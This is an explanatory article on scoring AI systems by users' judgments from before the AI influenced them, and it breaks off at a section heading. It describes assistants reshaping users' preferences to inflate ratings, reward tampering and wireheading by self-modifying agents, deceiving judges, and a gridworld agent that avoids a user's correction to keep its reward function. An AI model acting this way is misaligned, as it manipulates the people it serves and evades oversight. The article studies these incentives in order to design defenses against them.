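# Scoring AI systems by people's judgments from before the AI influenced them

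## Why the moment of judgment matters

Many AI systems learn from people's approval. A person rates an answer, clicks on a video or picks the better of two replies, and training adjusts the system to produce more of what people approved of. This method treats approval as a measure of the system's work, but approval also depends on the person who gives it. A system that talks to someone every day can change what she knows, expects and likes, so her ratings may rise because she has changed rather than because the work has improved.

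One remedy is to rate the system using a pre-influence judgment. This is a person's evaluation of outcomes or actions, and the behavior being rated could not have altered that evaluation. Several versions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system takes actions and learns to collect as much reward as it can. They differ mainly in when they take the judgment.

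### An assistant that learns from satisfaction ratings

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give a simple version of the problem in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. A designer wants a personal assistant to be useful, so the assistant regularly asks its user how satisfied she is, and training maximizes her expected satisfaction. This training doesn't distinguish between satisfying her preferences and changing them. The assistant may learn to make her easier to please, for instance by making her more willing to give high ratings, or by making her preferences so plain that a simple rule describes them.

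A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action. Here it represents the user's judgment, or a model of that judgment. A policy is the rule by which the assistant chooses its actions. During training on feedback, the assistant acts and receives these numbers, and its policy shifts toward the actions that scored higher. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who's in Charge?* that chatbot developers commonly fit a second model to people's preferences and use its output as the reward, although training now often includes synthetic data generated from written specifications as well. The planning horizon is the number of future rounds that count toward the score of an action taken now.

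In a made-up example, an assistant plans a user's dinner on ten evenings. It can simply help by proposing varied meals, each of which she rates 6. Or it can spend the first evening talking her out of her taste for variety, then serve the same pasta on the other nine. She rates the first evening 0 because she gets no decent dinner. She then rates the pasta 9 each night, although she would have rated it 3 before the assistant changed her taste.

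| Behavior and judge | Evening 1 | Each later evening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain help, either judge | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Shaping, changed user | 0 | 9 | 81 |
| Shaping, original user | 0 | 3 | 27 |

Shaping scores 81 and help scores 60 when the user rates the dinners as the evenings go by, but under the user's original judgment, the same dinners score 27 for shaping and 60 for help. The changed user really does enjoy the pasta, which makes this problem harder to diagnose than an assistant that forges the rating form.

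*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. A user called Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant that maximizes her future satisfaction can do better by soothing her worries about her health than by pressing her to eat well. Alice ends up content with her fast food, an outcome that might have horrified her when she made the request.

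The horizon matters in the dinner example too. Over $n$ evenings, plain help scores $6n$ and shaping scores $9(n-1)$, so the two tie at three evenings and shaping wins from the fourth onward. A designer could remove the problem here by letting the assistant count only two evenings ahead. This doesn't work in general, because a shorter horizon gets rid of slow manipulation but can leave the quick kind in place. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which is rewarded immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a short horizon favors it and a longer one includes the lost trust in the score.

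### Initial, current and counterfactual judgments

A designer who wants a judgment from before the influence can use one of three. The *initial* judgment is the one the user held at the start, which the designer records once and applies throughout. The *current* judgment is the one she holds just before each action, so the assistant checks it again every evening and uses it to score everything it predicts will follow. The *counterfactual* judgment is the one she would have held without the system. Nobody can observe it, so the designer has to estimate it by predicting how the user's views would have developed if the assistant had done nothing, or only something harmless.

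A person's current judgment comes before the AI's influence only in a weak sense. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a judgment read tonight, before the AI acts, cannot be affected by tonight's action. But the AI's actions last week may well have affected it.

On the first evening, all three judgments favor plain help. Suppose that on the sixth evening the user starts an exhausting new job and comes to prefer the pasta for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Under the initial judgment, the assistant keeps cooking varied meals because the recorded taste gives variety 6 and pasta 3. It switches to pasta under the current judgment, and also under the counterfactual judgment if the estimate took the job into account.

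In another version of the case, there is no new job, and the user has drifted toward pasta because the assistant happened to serve it three nights in a row while the shops were closed. Scoring by her current judgment again leads to pasta, while scoring by her counterfactual judgment leads back to variety, since she would still want variety without the assistant. It isn't obvious that variety is the better result, since she is the one eating the dinner and she now prefers pasta.

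Users also form these judgments as they answer, rather than recalling stored ones. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews a large body of psychological work in which people construct their preferences this way. For example, people rate a medical treatment more favorably when it is described by its survival rate than by its death rate, even though the probabilities are identical. On this view, asking the question is already an intervention. The idea of an original judgment still works in a more modest form, as the answer a person gave before the assistant acted, under particular circumstances that somebody chose.

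### How to read a causal influence diagram

Much of the argument about which designs work uses causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for rewards, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what information the system has when it decides.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the central rule: changing a variable X can be a means to reward only if X lies on a directed path, a chain of arrows all pointing the same way, from a decision to a reward. In the dinner example, one path runs from the assistant's plan to the meals to the rating. The problem is a second path, which runs from the plan to the user's taste to the rating. If the designer replaces the nightly rating with the judgment recorded on the first evening, the arrow from her later taste to the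 score disappears. The assistant can still affect her taste, but doing so no longer affects the score.

Both halves of the path are necessary. The user's taste on the day before she installed the assistant has a great effect on how she rates dinner, and an assistant that could choose it would profit, but no action can reach back to it. Everitt and colleagues accordingly distinguish whether a variable is *useful* to control from whether it is *possible* to control, and speak of an instrumental control incentive only where the two come together. In symbols, the incentive exists in a given situation if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

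$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U],$$

where both expectations are conditional on what the system knows when it decides. Here $U$ is the total score, and $U_{X_d}$ is the score if X alone had turned out as it would under $d$ while everything else went ahead as planned.

The dinner figures illustrate this, if choosing a ten-evening plan counts as one decision. With nightly ratings, the optimal plan is shaping, worth 81. If the system followed the same plan, including the pasta, but the user's taste stayed as it would have been under plain help, the total would fall to 27. The difference of 54 comes entirely from the change in her taste, so the system has an incentive to change it. With the original judgment, the optimal plan is help, which is worth 60 however her taste changes.

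Everitt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a recommender that is rewarded for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks, so the recommender may earn more reward by making her more emotional and her clicks easier to predict. The researchers suggest instead rewarding the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. This removes the incentive to change her opinions while still encouraging the recommender to offer things she likes. It works only if the model predicts what the original user would click, unaffected by the posts she has read since.

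A missing path rules out an incentive, but a path that is present shows only that the incentive is possible. In the dinner example with a horizon of two evenings, the arrows are the same, but shaping earns 9 and helping earns 12, so shaping is the worse choice. The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is. And a missing path rules out an incentive only if the designer hasn't forgotten an arrow. The same rule covers less ordinary cases, such as a system that can rewrite the program that computes its reward, with the program in place of the user's taste.

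Some paths to the reward run only through the system's own later decisions. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues show that influencing a variable on such a path is useful only for making it more informative. For example, an assistant may ask extra questions about what its user likes so that it can choose better later. This is often welcome, although Everitt and colleagues note that it could also take the form of an interrogation.

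### Ability, incentive, side effect and welcome influence

Evidence that AI systems change people's minds doesn't show that a scoring rule rewards them for it, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for leniency on acts that a participant had rated above the midpoint. Among the 47 participants who came back two weeks later, those ratings fell from 7.48 before the conversation to 6.98 right after it and 6.81 at the follow-up. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that they hadn't noticed the attempt to persuade them.

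The size of the effect calls for some caution. The chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people answer a second time, and the comparison ratings already averaged close to the middle. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses rule out this drift as the explanation. Either way, the experiment tested only the chatbot's ability to persuade, since the researchers told it to persuade and no reward depended on its success.

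An *incentive* to influence people is a property of the objective and the training, and an assistant can have one without wanting anything. Uesato and colleagues use the word for the kinds of behavior that a learning algorithm tends to produce, and they stress that a system tampers only if it has both the incentive and the capability. A weak assistant with a bad objective may therefore do no harm for years, until a more capable model takes over the same objective. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from incentive, which concerns whether the best-scoring policies would gain from control over a variable.

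Real ratings provide weak evidence that such incentives exist. Sharma and colleagues examined user feedback on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, for interactions with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users gave these interactions a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline, so training that maximized thumbs-up ratings would presumably produce more of them. But the researchers measured the potential for distortion, mostly without observing whether it happened, and they acknowledge that people may simply like to defer. The finding also doesn't establish whether the conversation changed the judgment behind the rating or just suited the judgment the user already had.

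Influence can occur without an incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues exclude such *side effects* from their definition of a control incentive. Even if every optimal policy changes a variable X in some regular way, there is no control incentive if X has no path to the reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, found that removing the incentive from a simulated recommender slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulation assumes that people grow more interested in whatever they see. They conclude that removing the incentive gives safety only where unmotivated behavior is harmless. Whether it is harmless in chatbots is an open question. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) observes that a user's next prompt may partly reflect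 the assistant's previous replies, and that a harmful course can develop while both sides pursue reasonable goals.

People would also welcome some kinds of influence. A language tutor who left a student's tastes and judgments unchanged would have failed the student, and Carroll and colleagues make the same point about educational assistants and therapy chatbots, where beneficial influence may be the main reason to use the product. In the dinner example, the assistant might have taught the user to cook, and she might then have rated her old favorites lower with good reason. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition among the ways preferences change, and argues that avoiding undesirable shifts would require someone to distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. People have their own views about which changes are legitimate,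 which *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls preference-change preferences. For example, a person may accept that argument or practice should alter her tastes but reject a process that works on her without her knowledge.

A causal influence diagram has no symbol for that distinction. The arrow from the assistant to the user's taste looks the same whether the assistant taught the user to cook or deceived them, so a designer who cuts the path from taste to score stops rewarding both. Earlier judgments also go out of date, even if the assistant influences nobody. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems closely tied to their users' historical preferences will become progressively misaligned as people and their surroundings change. Any proposal to score a system by an earlier or hypothetical judgment therefore has to specify which path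 from the system's actions to its score it cuts, and what the person loses when that path is cut.

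## Agents that plan by the reward function they have now

Everitt and colleagues use the name current-reward-function optimization for scoring an action by the judgment in force when the system chooses it. The reward function may change later, and the action may even cause the change, but the new function is not used to score that action.

In symbols, let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, and let $\Theta_t$ be the settings that fix the reward function at that time, so that the state earns reward $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$. The process ends at time $m$. At time $k$, a standard agent chooses the action that maximizes the expected value of

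$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

while a current-reward-function agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Only one subscript differs, but $\Theta_k$ is already fixed when the agent chooses. In the dinner example, that difference alone makes the assistant switch from shaping to plain help on the first evening.

### Programs that can rewrite their own goals

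Researchers first worked on this idea for software that can edit itself, where the reward function is a piece of code. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that defines its goal. The program makes a rewrite only after finding a proof that it will bring higher expected utility (the equivalent of reward here) than leaving the code alone. The proof uses the program's current utility function, so the program can adopt a new one only if doing so is provably better by the standard of the old one.

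This rule preserves whatever the old reward function scores, even if it isn't sensible. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which a program earns the most reward by repeating one pleasurable action forever, as fast as possible. The program may then delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, since this counts as an improvement under its current reward function.

In 2011 Daniel Dewey drew a related contrast between two kinds of agent. A conventional reinforcement learning agent predicts its reward signal and maximizes it, so it can succeed by seizing control of the signal. Dewey's alternative, the observation-utility maximizer, applies its own utility function to what it expects to observe. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that the conventional agent works against each defense its designers try, and that switching to an observation-utility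 maximizer removes the problem.

Someone still has to supply the utility function. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, call this the main drawback of agents with hand-written utility functions. They describe Dewey's proposal as an attempt to let the agent learn the function instead. But an agent that learns from people can change what it learns by influencing them. Demski and Garrabrant warn that an observation-utility agent could have a reason to drug the humans it learns from, because this would make its job easier.

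*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways of valuing the future. Its example is a chess program that earns reward for winning. A bug in the program's text interface lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1, the maximum, whatever happens on the board.

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with the function it will have at that moment. It submits the command. If $\gamma$ is the factor by which it discounts each further step, the total becomes $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$, and no other plan can beat that.
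- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present function, but it predicts its later moves as if its present policy would still be choosing them. The command makes no difference to its forecast, so it may submit it or not.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present function, but it predicts the moves that the altered program would really make. The altered program would have no reason to win at chess, so the realistic agent leaves the command alone.

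Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had shown that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt, Filan and colleagues dropped that requirement. They proved that every policy a realistic agent might adopt along its actual course of action remains optimal under its initial utility function, however the agent breaks ties. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent is realistic.

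That conclusion depends on measuring harm by each agent's *initial* utility function, which they assumed captures what the designers want. If the designers got that function wrong, the realistic agent will try to keep the mistake. Everitt, Filan and colleagues count it as a fault that this agent will resist a designer who tries to correct it and, if it is supposed to learn its values over time, will prefer to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

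None of this addresses another form of cheating, in which the chess program leaves its utility function alone but alters the board program so that it reports wins. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied four kinds of agent with access to a "delusion box", which gives an agent control over its own inputs, and found that it undermined the utility function of three of them. Similarly, an assistant scored by a human judge could leave her taste unchanged but deceive her about what she got. She may rate a frozen dinner 6 because the assistant told her it was fresh. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, and their remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's own beliefs about the state of the world. For a human judge, this would presumably mean telling her everything the assistant has found out.

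### Rocks and diamonds

A current-reward-function agent may use a different reward function at each step, so it can pursue one goal now and a conflicting one later. This is called *time-inconsistency* (TI). Everitt and colleagues distinguish *TI-considering* agents, which take into account that their later decisions will follow later reward functions, from *TI-ignoring* agents, which plan as if they will always use their present one. These closely resemble the realistic agent and the ignorant agent, respectively.

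The two designs can lead to very different behavior, as a small grid example shows. An agent walks from square to square and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designer wants it to bring diamonds, but no rocks, to a goal area. One square holds the reward setting for rocks and another holds the setting for diamonds. Each setting flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its square. The settings start out wrong, but if the agent walks over a square occupied by a user, the user sets both to their intended values.

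| Reward settings | Each rock in the goal area | Each diamond in the goal area |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | +1 | −1 |
| After the user's correction | −1 | +1 |
| After the standard agent's rewrite | +1 | +1 |

The **standard agent** rewrites the settings so that rocks and diamonds both count +1, then collects both. In the causal influence diagram, a path runs from its first action $A_1$ to the next reward function $\Theta_2$ and then directly to the reward. The designer wanted the agent to earn reward only along the other path, which runs from the action through the positions of the rocks and diamonds.

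The **TI-considering agent** walks around the user, leaves the settings alone and gathers rocks. The arrow from $\Theta_2$ to the score has gone, because the agent scores everything by $\Theta_1$. But a longer path remains:

$$A_1 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow A_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow R(S_3;\Theta_1).$$

The agent's next reward function guides its next action, which moves objects around, and the agent scores their positions by its current reward function. It can predict that passing over the user would make it start gathering diamonds, and its current function subtracts a point for each diamond. It also has no reason to rewrite its reward function as the standard agent does, because it would then value diamonds too and bring some to the goal area. Its best option is to keep its reward function unchanged.

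The **TI-ignoring agent** plans as if $A_2$ would follow $\Theta_1$ whatever happened. In its diagram $\Theta_2$ therefore has no outgoing arrows, and the agent gains nothing by avoiding the user or tampering with the settings. It sets out to collect rocks and crosses the user's position on the way, where the user corrects it. At the next step it reads the new function, makes a new plan and gathers diamonds as the designer intended.

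This result depends partly on the layout. The user stands directly below the starting square, with a wall to one side of the agent, so the direct route to the rocks passes over the user. The TI-ignoring agent has no reason to avoid or seek a correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would go on gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues contrast it with a *direct learning* agent, which treats the user's corrections as evidence about an intended reward function it does not yet know. This agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it has grounds to trust her. However, the designer must specify how the user's corrections relate to what she intends, and the agent cannot test that specification through experience within the model because it never observes the intended reward. If the designer specifies this relationship badly, the agent may dismiss a sound correction as uninformative.

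Indifference also leaves the TI-ignoring agent open to accidents. If the shortest way to the rocks led across a setting square, it would step on the square and flip its own reward. Anyone could also get it to accept a new reward function by offering even the smallest bonus for the change, since its forecast would include the bonus but ignore the change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues list self-damage as the main risk for their ignorant agent, and resistance to modification as the main risk for the realistic one.

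The two designs therefore fail in opposite circumstances, and Everitt and colleagues recommend choosing between them by asking whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Designers may also get one or the other without choosing, because of the learning algorithm they use. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, an algorithm that learns the value of an action given how the agent will really behave next, are TI-considering. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will always take the best-looking action next, may be TI-ignoring.

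An agent that relies on a forecast that may be false can plan badly even when nobody tampers with anything. Suppose the assistant knows on Monday that the user's new job starts on Wednesday and that she will then want pasta. A TI-ignoring assistant plans the whole week around what she wants on Monday and buys fresh vegetables for every night. On Wednesday it drops the plan, and the vegetables rot. Agents that anticipate changes in their objective can hedge against them. Everitt and colleagues count this in favor of direct learning and of scoring by the user's counterfactual judgment.

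### Three assumptions, and a person in place of the program

These results hold only if the diagrams have no arrows other than those already mentioned. Everitt and colleagues state this requirement as three assumptions about the reward function.

- It is *private*: it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. There is no arrow from $\Theta_t$ to any later state.
- It is *uninformative*: once the agent has the present state and its own action, the reward function gives no further information about what will happen next.
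- It is *state-based*: the reward for a given moment depends on the state of the world at that moment, and not on which reward function is in force then.

If all three assumptions hold, the only reason a TI-considering agent could have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function, even if only the private and state-based assumptions hold.

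The assumptions can fail even for software. If others can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. A TI-considering agent might also change its reward function just to see how the user responds, if her response revealed something useful.

Everitt and colleagues wrote these assumptions for a reward function inside a machine. If a person's judgment replaces $\Theta$, the privacy assumption fails, because people act on what they think. This is an inference from their diagrams, not a result in their paper. The user's taste affects what she buys, cooks and recommends to friends, and each of these changes the state of the world without going through the assistant's actions.

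Suppose that on the sixth evening of the dinner example, the user is going to cook for herself on the last four evenings, and her new job is about to turn her toward pasta. By the judgment she holds tonight, a varied meal is worth 6 and pasta 3. If the assistant serves a good dinner tonight and otherwise leaves her alone, the total is 6 plus four pasta dinners at 3, or 18. If it instead uses tonight to criticize pasta, she gets no decent dinner but goes on cooking varied meals, and the total is four times 6, or 24. Persuading her therefore scores higher, even though both totals use only the judgment she held before the assistant acted.

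The assistant can affect its score by changing the user's later taste, which changes what she cooks and therefore the meals that her present judgment scores. Making the assistant TI-ignoring doesn't prevent this, because that design leaves out only the effects on the assistant's own later decisions, and the decisions here are the user's. Treating the reward function as a private computer model of her judgment doesn't help either. Her mind then becomes part of the state of the world, and the assistant can still gain by changing it whenever her later behavior affects the outcomes that the model scores.

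Unlike the standard assistant, which gains by making the user easy to please, this one gains by getting her later self to act in ways that serve her present judgment. That often means holding her to that judgment, a form of lock-in. She may want this, for instance if she asked for help keeping up an exercise plan. But an opinion she doesn't hold now might produce more useful behavior. For example, an exaggerated fear of pasta might keep her cooking varied meals more reliably than her honest preference for variety would.

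The assistant can also learn from her judgment. If she thinks less of a restaurant after going there, the change is evidence about the restaurant. A TI-considering assistant could therefore have a reason to provoke changes in her opinions so that it can learn from them.

The state-based assumption fits poorly with what people ordinarily want. If the user is asked on Monday about Friday's dinner, she may say that she wants whatever she will enjoy on Friday. Her present judgment then depends on her future one, which restores the arrow that the designer removed. The assistant can raise Friday's score, as judged on Monday, by changing what she will enjoy on Friday. In the extreme case, where she cares only about her later satisfaction, the current-reward-function objective becomes the standard one. The designer can insist that the reward function score only the meals, but it then leaves out her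 enjoyment of them and any objection she has to the manipulation itself.

A designer can get closer to privacy by choosing judges who rate records of other users' conversations and take no further part in those users' lives. These judges can act on their opinions only in ways that barely affect the outcomes they are scoring. But they know less than the users do about whether the help was any good.

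### A person who disagrees with herself

People can be time-inconsistent with no AI involved. *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a person with two sources of reward, a long-term one such as health and a short-term one such as sweets. At each turn, she weights rewards $\tau$ turns ahead by $\gamma_l^\tau$ if they are long-term and $\gamma_s^\tau$ if they are short-term, where $\gamma_s$ is smaller than $\gamma_l$. She therefore plans to eat well while a cake is distant and has almost no weight, but eats the cake once it is in front of her and has full weight.

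Suppose a designer builds an assistant to pursue her judgment as it is today. With discount factors of $\gamma_l = 1$ for the long-term source of reward and $\gamma_s = 0.5$ for the short-term source (sweets), the short-term source will have about a thousandth of its current relative weight ten turns from now. After the first few turns, the assistant in effect ignores sweets. Armstrong objects that this almost destroys one of the person's sources of reward. In a comment on his post, Vanessa Kosoy replied that freezing the judgment is right by definition, because someone who follows a certain utility function and has to design an agent now would rationally give it that same function.

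Kosoy's argument is sound for a person who endorses today's weighting for her whole future. It is less persuasive for someone who thinks of herself as a healthy eater with a weakness for cake and would like to stay that way. Armstrong suggests that such a person might want a reward function that keeps roughly her present mix of healthy eating and cake. Of the two gridworld designs, the one that reads her judgment afresh every turn and ignores time-inconsistency reproduces her wavering, with salads planned for next week and cake tonight. The TI-considering design predicts the wavering and so has a reason to stop it.

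### A test with trained agents

Most of this work is theoretical, and its agents plan perfectly. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a version for ordinary reinforcement learning. It works with agents that store their experiences in a buffer, train on samples from it and learn to estimate how much reward will follow from each action. Each experience records a state, an action, the observed reward and the next state. The method treats every new experience as a proposed change to the agent's values and decides whether the agent should learn from it:

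1. The system compares the observed reward with the prediction of its own reward model. If the two nearly agree, the experience goes into the buffer without further checks.
2. If they disagree, the system copies the learner twice and trains both copies for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It runs the two resulting policies from the same starting states and scores both with its present estimator, which it freezes for the comparison.
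4. It keeps the experience if the policy trained on it scores at least as well as the other policy. Otherwise it throws the experience away and resets the environment.

The estimator adds up the rewards that the model predicts over $n$ steps and uses the learned value function for everything after that:

$$\hat G_n=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t R_\psi(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n,a_n).$$

$R_\psi$ is the reward model, $Q_\theta$ estimates future reward from a given state and action, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $R_\psi$ and $Q_\theta$ both keep learning between checks, so the agent always judges by its current values rather than its original ones.

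In Box Moving, one of the test tasks, the agent is supposed to move a box upward by stepping on arrows. A square at the bottom gives a spurious +5 reward each time the agent presses it, and an agent that seeks this bonus keeps stepping on the down arrow and pushes the box the wrong way. When the agent first gets the +5, the copy that trains on that experience learns to go back for more of it. The frozen estimator still assigns value to upward movement, so that copy gets a lower score and the system discards the experience. In a variant where collecting the bonus doesn't interfere with moving the box, the system accepts every experience and learns the best policy.

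The forecasts need to cover many training steps. Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing the policy before and after a single step, but this did not reliably prevent hacking. One step barely changes the behavior, and by the time the behavior does change, the estimator has already shifted to score it highly.

#### What the method guarantees

Opryshko and colleagues prove three results, assuming that the estimator comes within $\varepsilon$ of the true expected return for both policies. The system rejects an experience if learning from it would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$, and accepts it if learning from it would raise the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$. Whenever the system accepts an experience, the policy trained on it is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the alternative.

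The factor of two is needed because the estimator can be too low on one policy and too high on the other. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 3, and the true return is 50 without the experience and 43 with it. At worst the estimates are 47 and 46, and the system still rejects the experience. If the true return with the experience is 45, the estimates may be 47 and 48, and the system accepts the experience even though it lowers the true return. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real margin to be smaller, since the same estimator scores both policies from the same starting states and many errors should cancel out.

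The size of $\varepsilon$ depends on the two learned parts:

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R+\gamma^n\varepsilon_Q,$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_Q$ are the largest errors of the reward model and the value estimate in any state. (The formula also assumes an exact model of the environment.) With the usual gridworld settings, $\gamma=0.95$ and $n=30$, this comes to about $15.7\,\varepsilon_R + 0.21\,\varepsilon_Q$. A reward model that is wrong by 0.1 somewhere, on a scale from −1 to 1, could by itself push the $2\varepsilon$ margin to about 3.1, when the largest possible return is 20. The places where the model errs most may well be the ones that matter, because its early training data contain no examples of hacking. The guarantee also covers each decision separately, so it puts no limit on what a long series of small losses can add up to.

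#### Seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten random seeds for each. In the robot tasks, the spurious rewards imitate tampering or faulty sensors. A robot arm, for example, receives an extra 50 points if it stays in one small region for 15 frames, as though it were holding down a button. The researchers compared the method with the same learner without the check, with a learner trained on the true reward, and with a policy frozen after its initial training.

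The unprotected learners exploited the spurious rewards. The protected learners came close to the performance of the learner trained on the true reward in all seven tasks. In the robot tasks, the frozen policy did much worse than the protected learners, so their protection there didn't come from a failure to learn.

The result is less impressive against a different baseline, in which Opryshko and colleagues froze only the reward model after the initial training, dropped the check and let the agent keep learning to earn that model's reward. This amounts to scoring by the initial judgment, and it matched the learner trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where the agent can take a forbidden shortcut without penalty when no supervisor is present. There, nine of the ten seeds ended below the worst seed of the learner trained on the true reward.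 The other exception was Tomato Watering, where the comparison isn't fair because the full method had help that the baseline lacked. So an early record of the right judgment was often sufficient, and the check was worth having where the record contained errors.

The version of rocks and diamonds in these tests also differs from the original. The agent starts with a reward function that correctly prefers diamonds, a switch raises the observed reward for rocks to +10, and no user corrects a mistake. The experiment therefore tests whether the agent can protect a good reward function, which the TI-considering design does well, but not whether the agent would accept the correction of a bad one.

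#### Clean data and computing time

The method needs initial data that contain no hacking. Without such data, the reward model cannot distinguish progress from cheating, and in Box Moving the protected agent did no better than the unprotected one. After 100 initial training steps, the agent avoided hacking on some random seeds, and after 300 it did so on all of them. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected the data in copies of each task from which they had removed the opportunity to cheat. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely trigger the bonus.

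Detection became less reliable when the real task looked different from the safe copy. In Absent Supervisor, raising the number of supervisors on the screen from one to ten, a purely visual change, was enough to cause this. In Tomato Watering, where a bucket makes every plant look watered, the method worked only because the researchers gave it a model of the environment that was unaffected by the bucket.

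Each check takes a lot of computation. With the usual gridworld settings, checking one doubtful experience takes 10,000 extra training updates and 1,200 simulated steps. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training, even though the system checked only experiences with surprising rewards.

#### If the judge were a person

No people took part in these experiments. In each task, the researchers wrote the intended reward as a formula and added a bonus to it as the hack. A person's ratings are harder to separate into an intended reward and a hack. The guarantees measure error against an intended reward, so if a user's view has changed, someone has to decide whether the old or the new view is the intended one before $\varepsilon$ means anything.

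Clean initial data would also be harder to get, because the gridworld method requires a copy of the situation in which influence is impossible, and no such copy exists for a user. Ratings from her first days with an assistant might work, or ratings by outsiders who never talk to it, but both would cover only part of what she later asks for. The system would also need to simulate how she responds to two different policies, which is much harder than simulating a box on a grid.

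The check could miss slow influence. In the gridworlds, the system examines an experience only if the observed reward differs from the prediction by at least 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a chatbot's flattery raises a user's rating of flattering answers by 0.02 a week. The reward model keeps learning from the ratings it accepts, so its predictions rise too and the gap never reaches 0.05. After 50 weeks, the user's ratings have risen by a full point, half the scale, without triggering a check. Opryshko and colleagues note that the threshold can be set to zero, which takes more computation, but each comparison would still use an estimator that had learned from all the earlier changes.

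The system would reject sudden changes in a user's ratings, including good ones. Suppose the dinner assistant teaches the user to cook, and she starts rating her old takeaway meals much lower. A copy of the assistant that learns from the new ratings orders less takeaway. The frozen estimator still rates takeaway highly, so it gives that copy the lower score. The system then discards her new ratings and keeps ordering takeaway.

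## Approval of actions the agent did not take

The designs described so far need a reward function that can score futures the system has only predicted. Asking a person what she thinks of a particular action is usually easier, but the action may change her mind before she answers. In 2020, Uesato and colleagues proposed *decoupled approval*, in which an assistant takes one action, asks its user about another that it picked separately, and learns only from her answer.

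### Approval-directed agents

The idea goes back to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose 2014 essay on it is available as Arbital's *Approval directed agents* (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles). Christiano imagines a person called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Before each step, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead take the action that best served its goal, whatever Hugh thought.

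This limits what Arthur can do. In chess, for example, he plays the moves that Hugh would think are good, which may not be the best moves. Christiano replies that Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, so Arthur can predict what Hugh would say after several hours of thought, or with help from assistants and powerful computers. A very long period of reflection might change Hugh's priorities, so Christiano favors conditions close to ordinary life, such as what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk.

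The agent also commits itself to very little in advance. When something unforeseen happens, Arthur does what Hugh would approve of in that situation, and Hugh can approve of changes to Arthur's design. This scores actions by Hugh's current judgment, so it avoids relying on a judgment recorded at the start that may be out of date.

In one version, Arthur learns to predict Hugh's ratings from examples. Christiano claims that even this Arthur will not try to manipulate the ratings, but he adds an important qualification. Arthur's predictions of the ratings depend on his predictions of his own behavior, because what Hugh says later depends on what Arthur does now.

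Christiano gave a more practical design in 2016 in *Concrete approval-directed agents*, on Arbital. The system carries out most of its chosen actions without review but sets aside a small random share for possible review. When a human operator reviews one of these, she scores a description of it before the system acts, and the system then chooses again. Training aims to make the system choose the action the operator would score highest if she reviewed it.

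### Asking before acting

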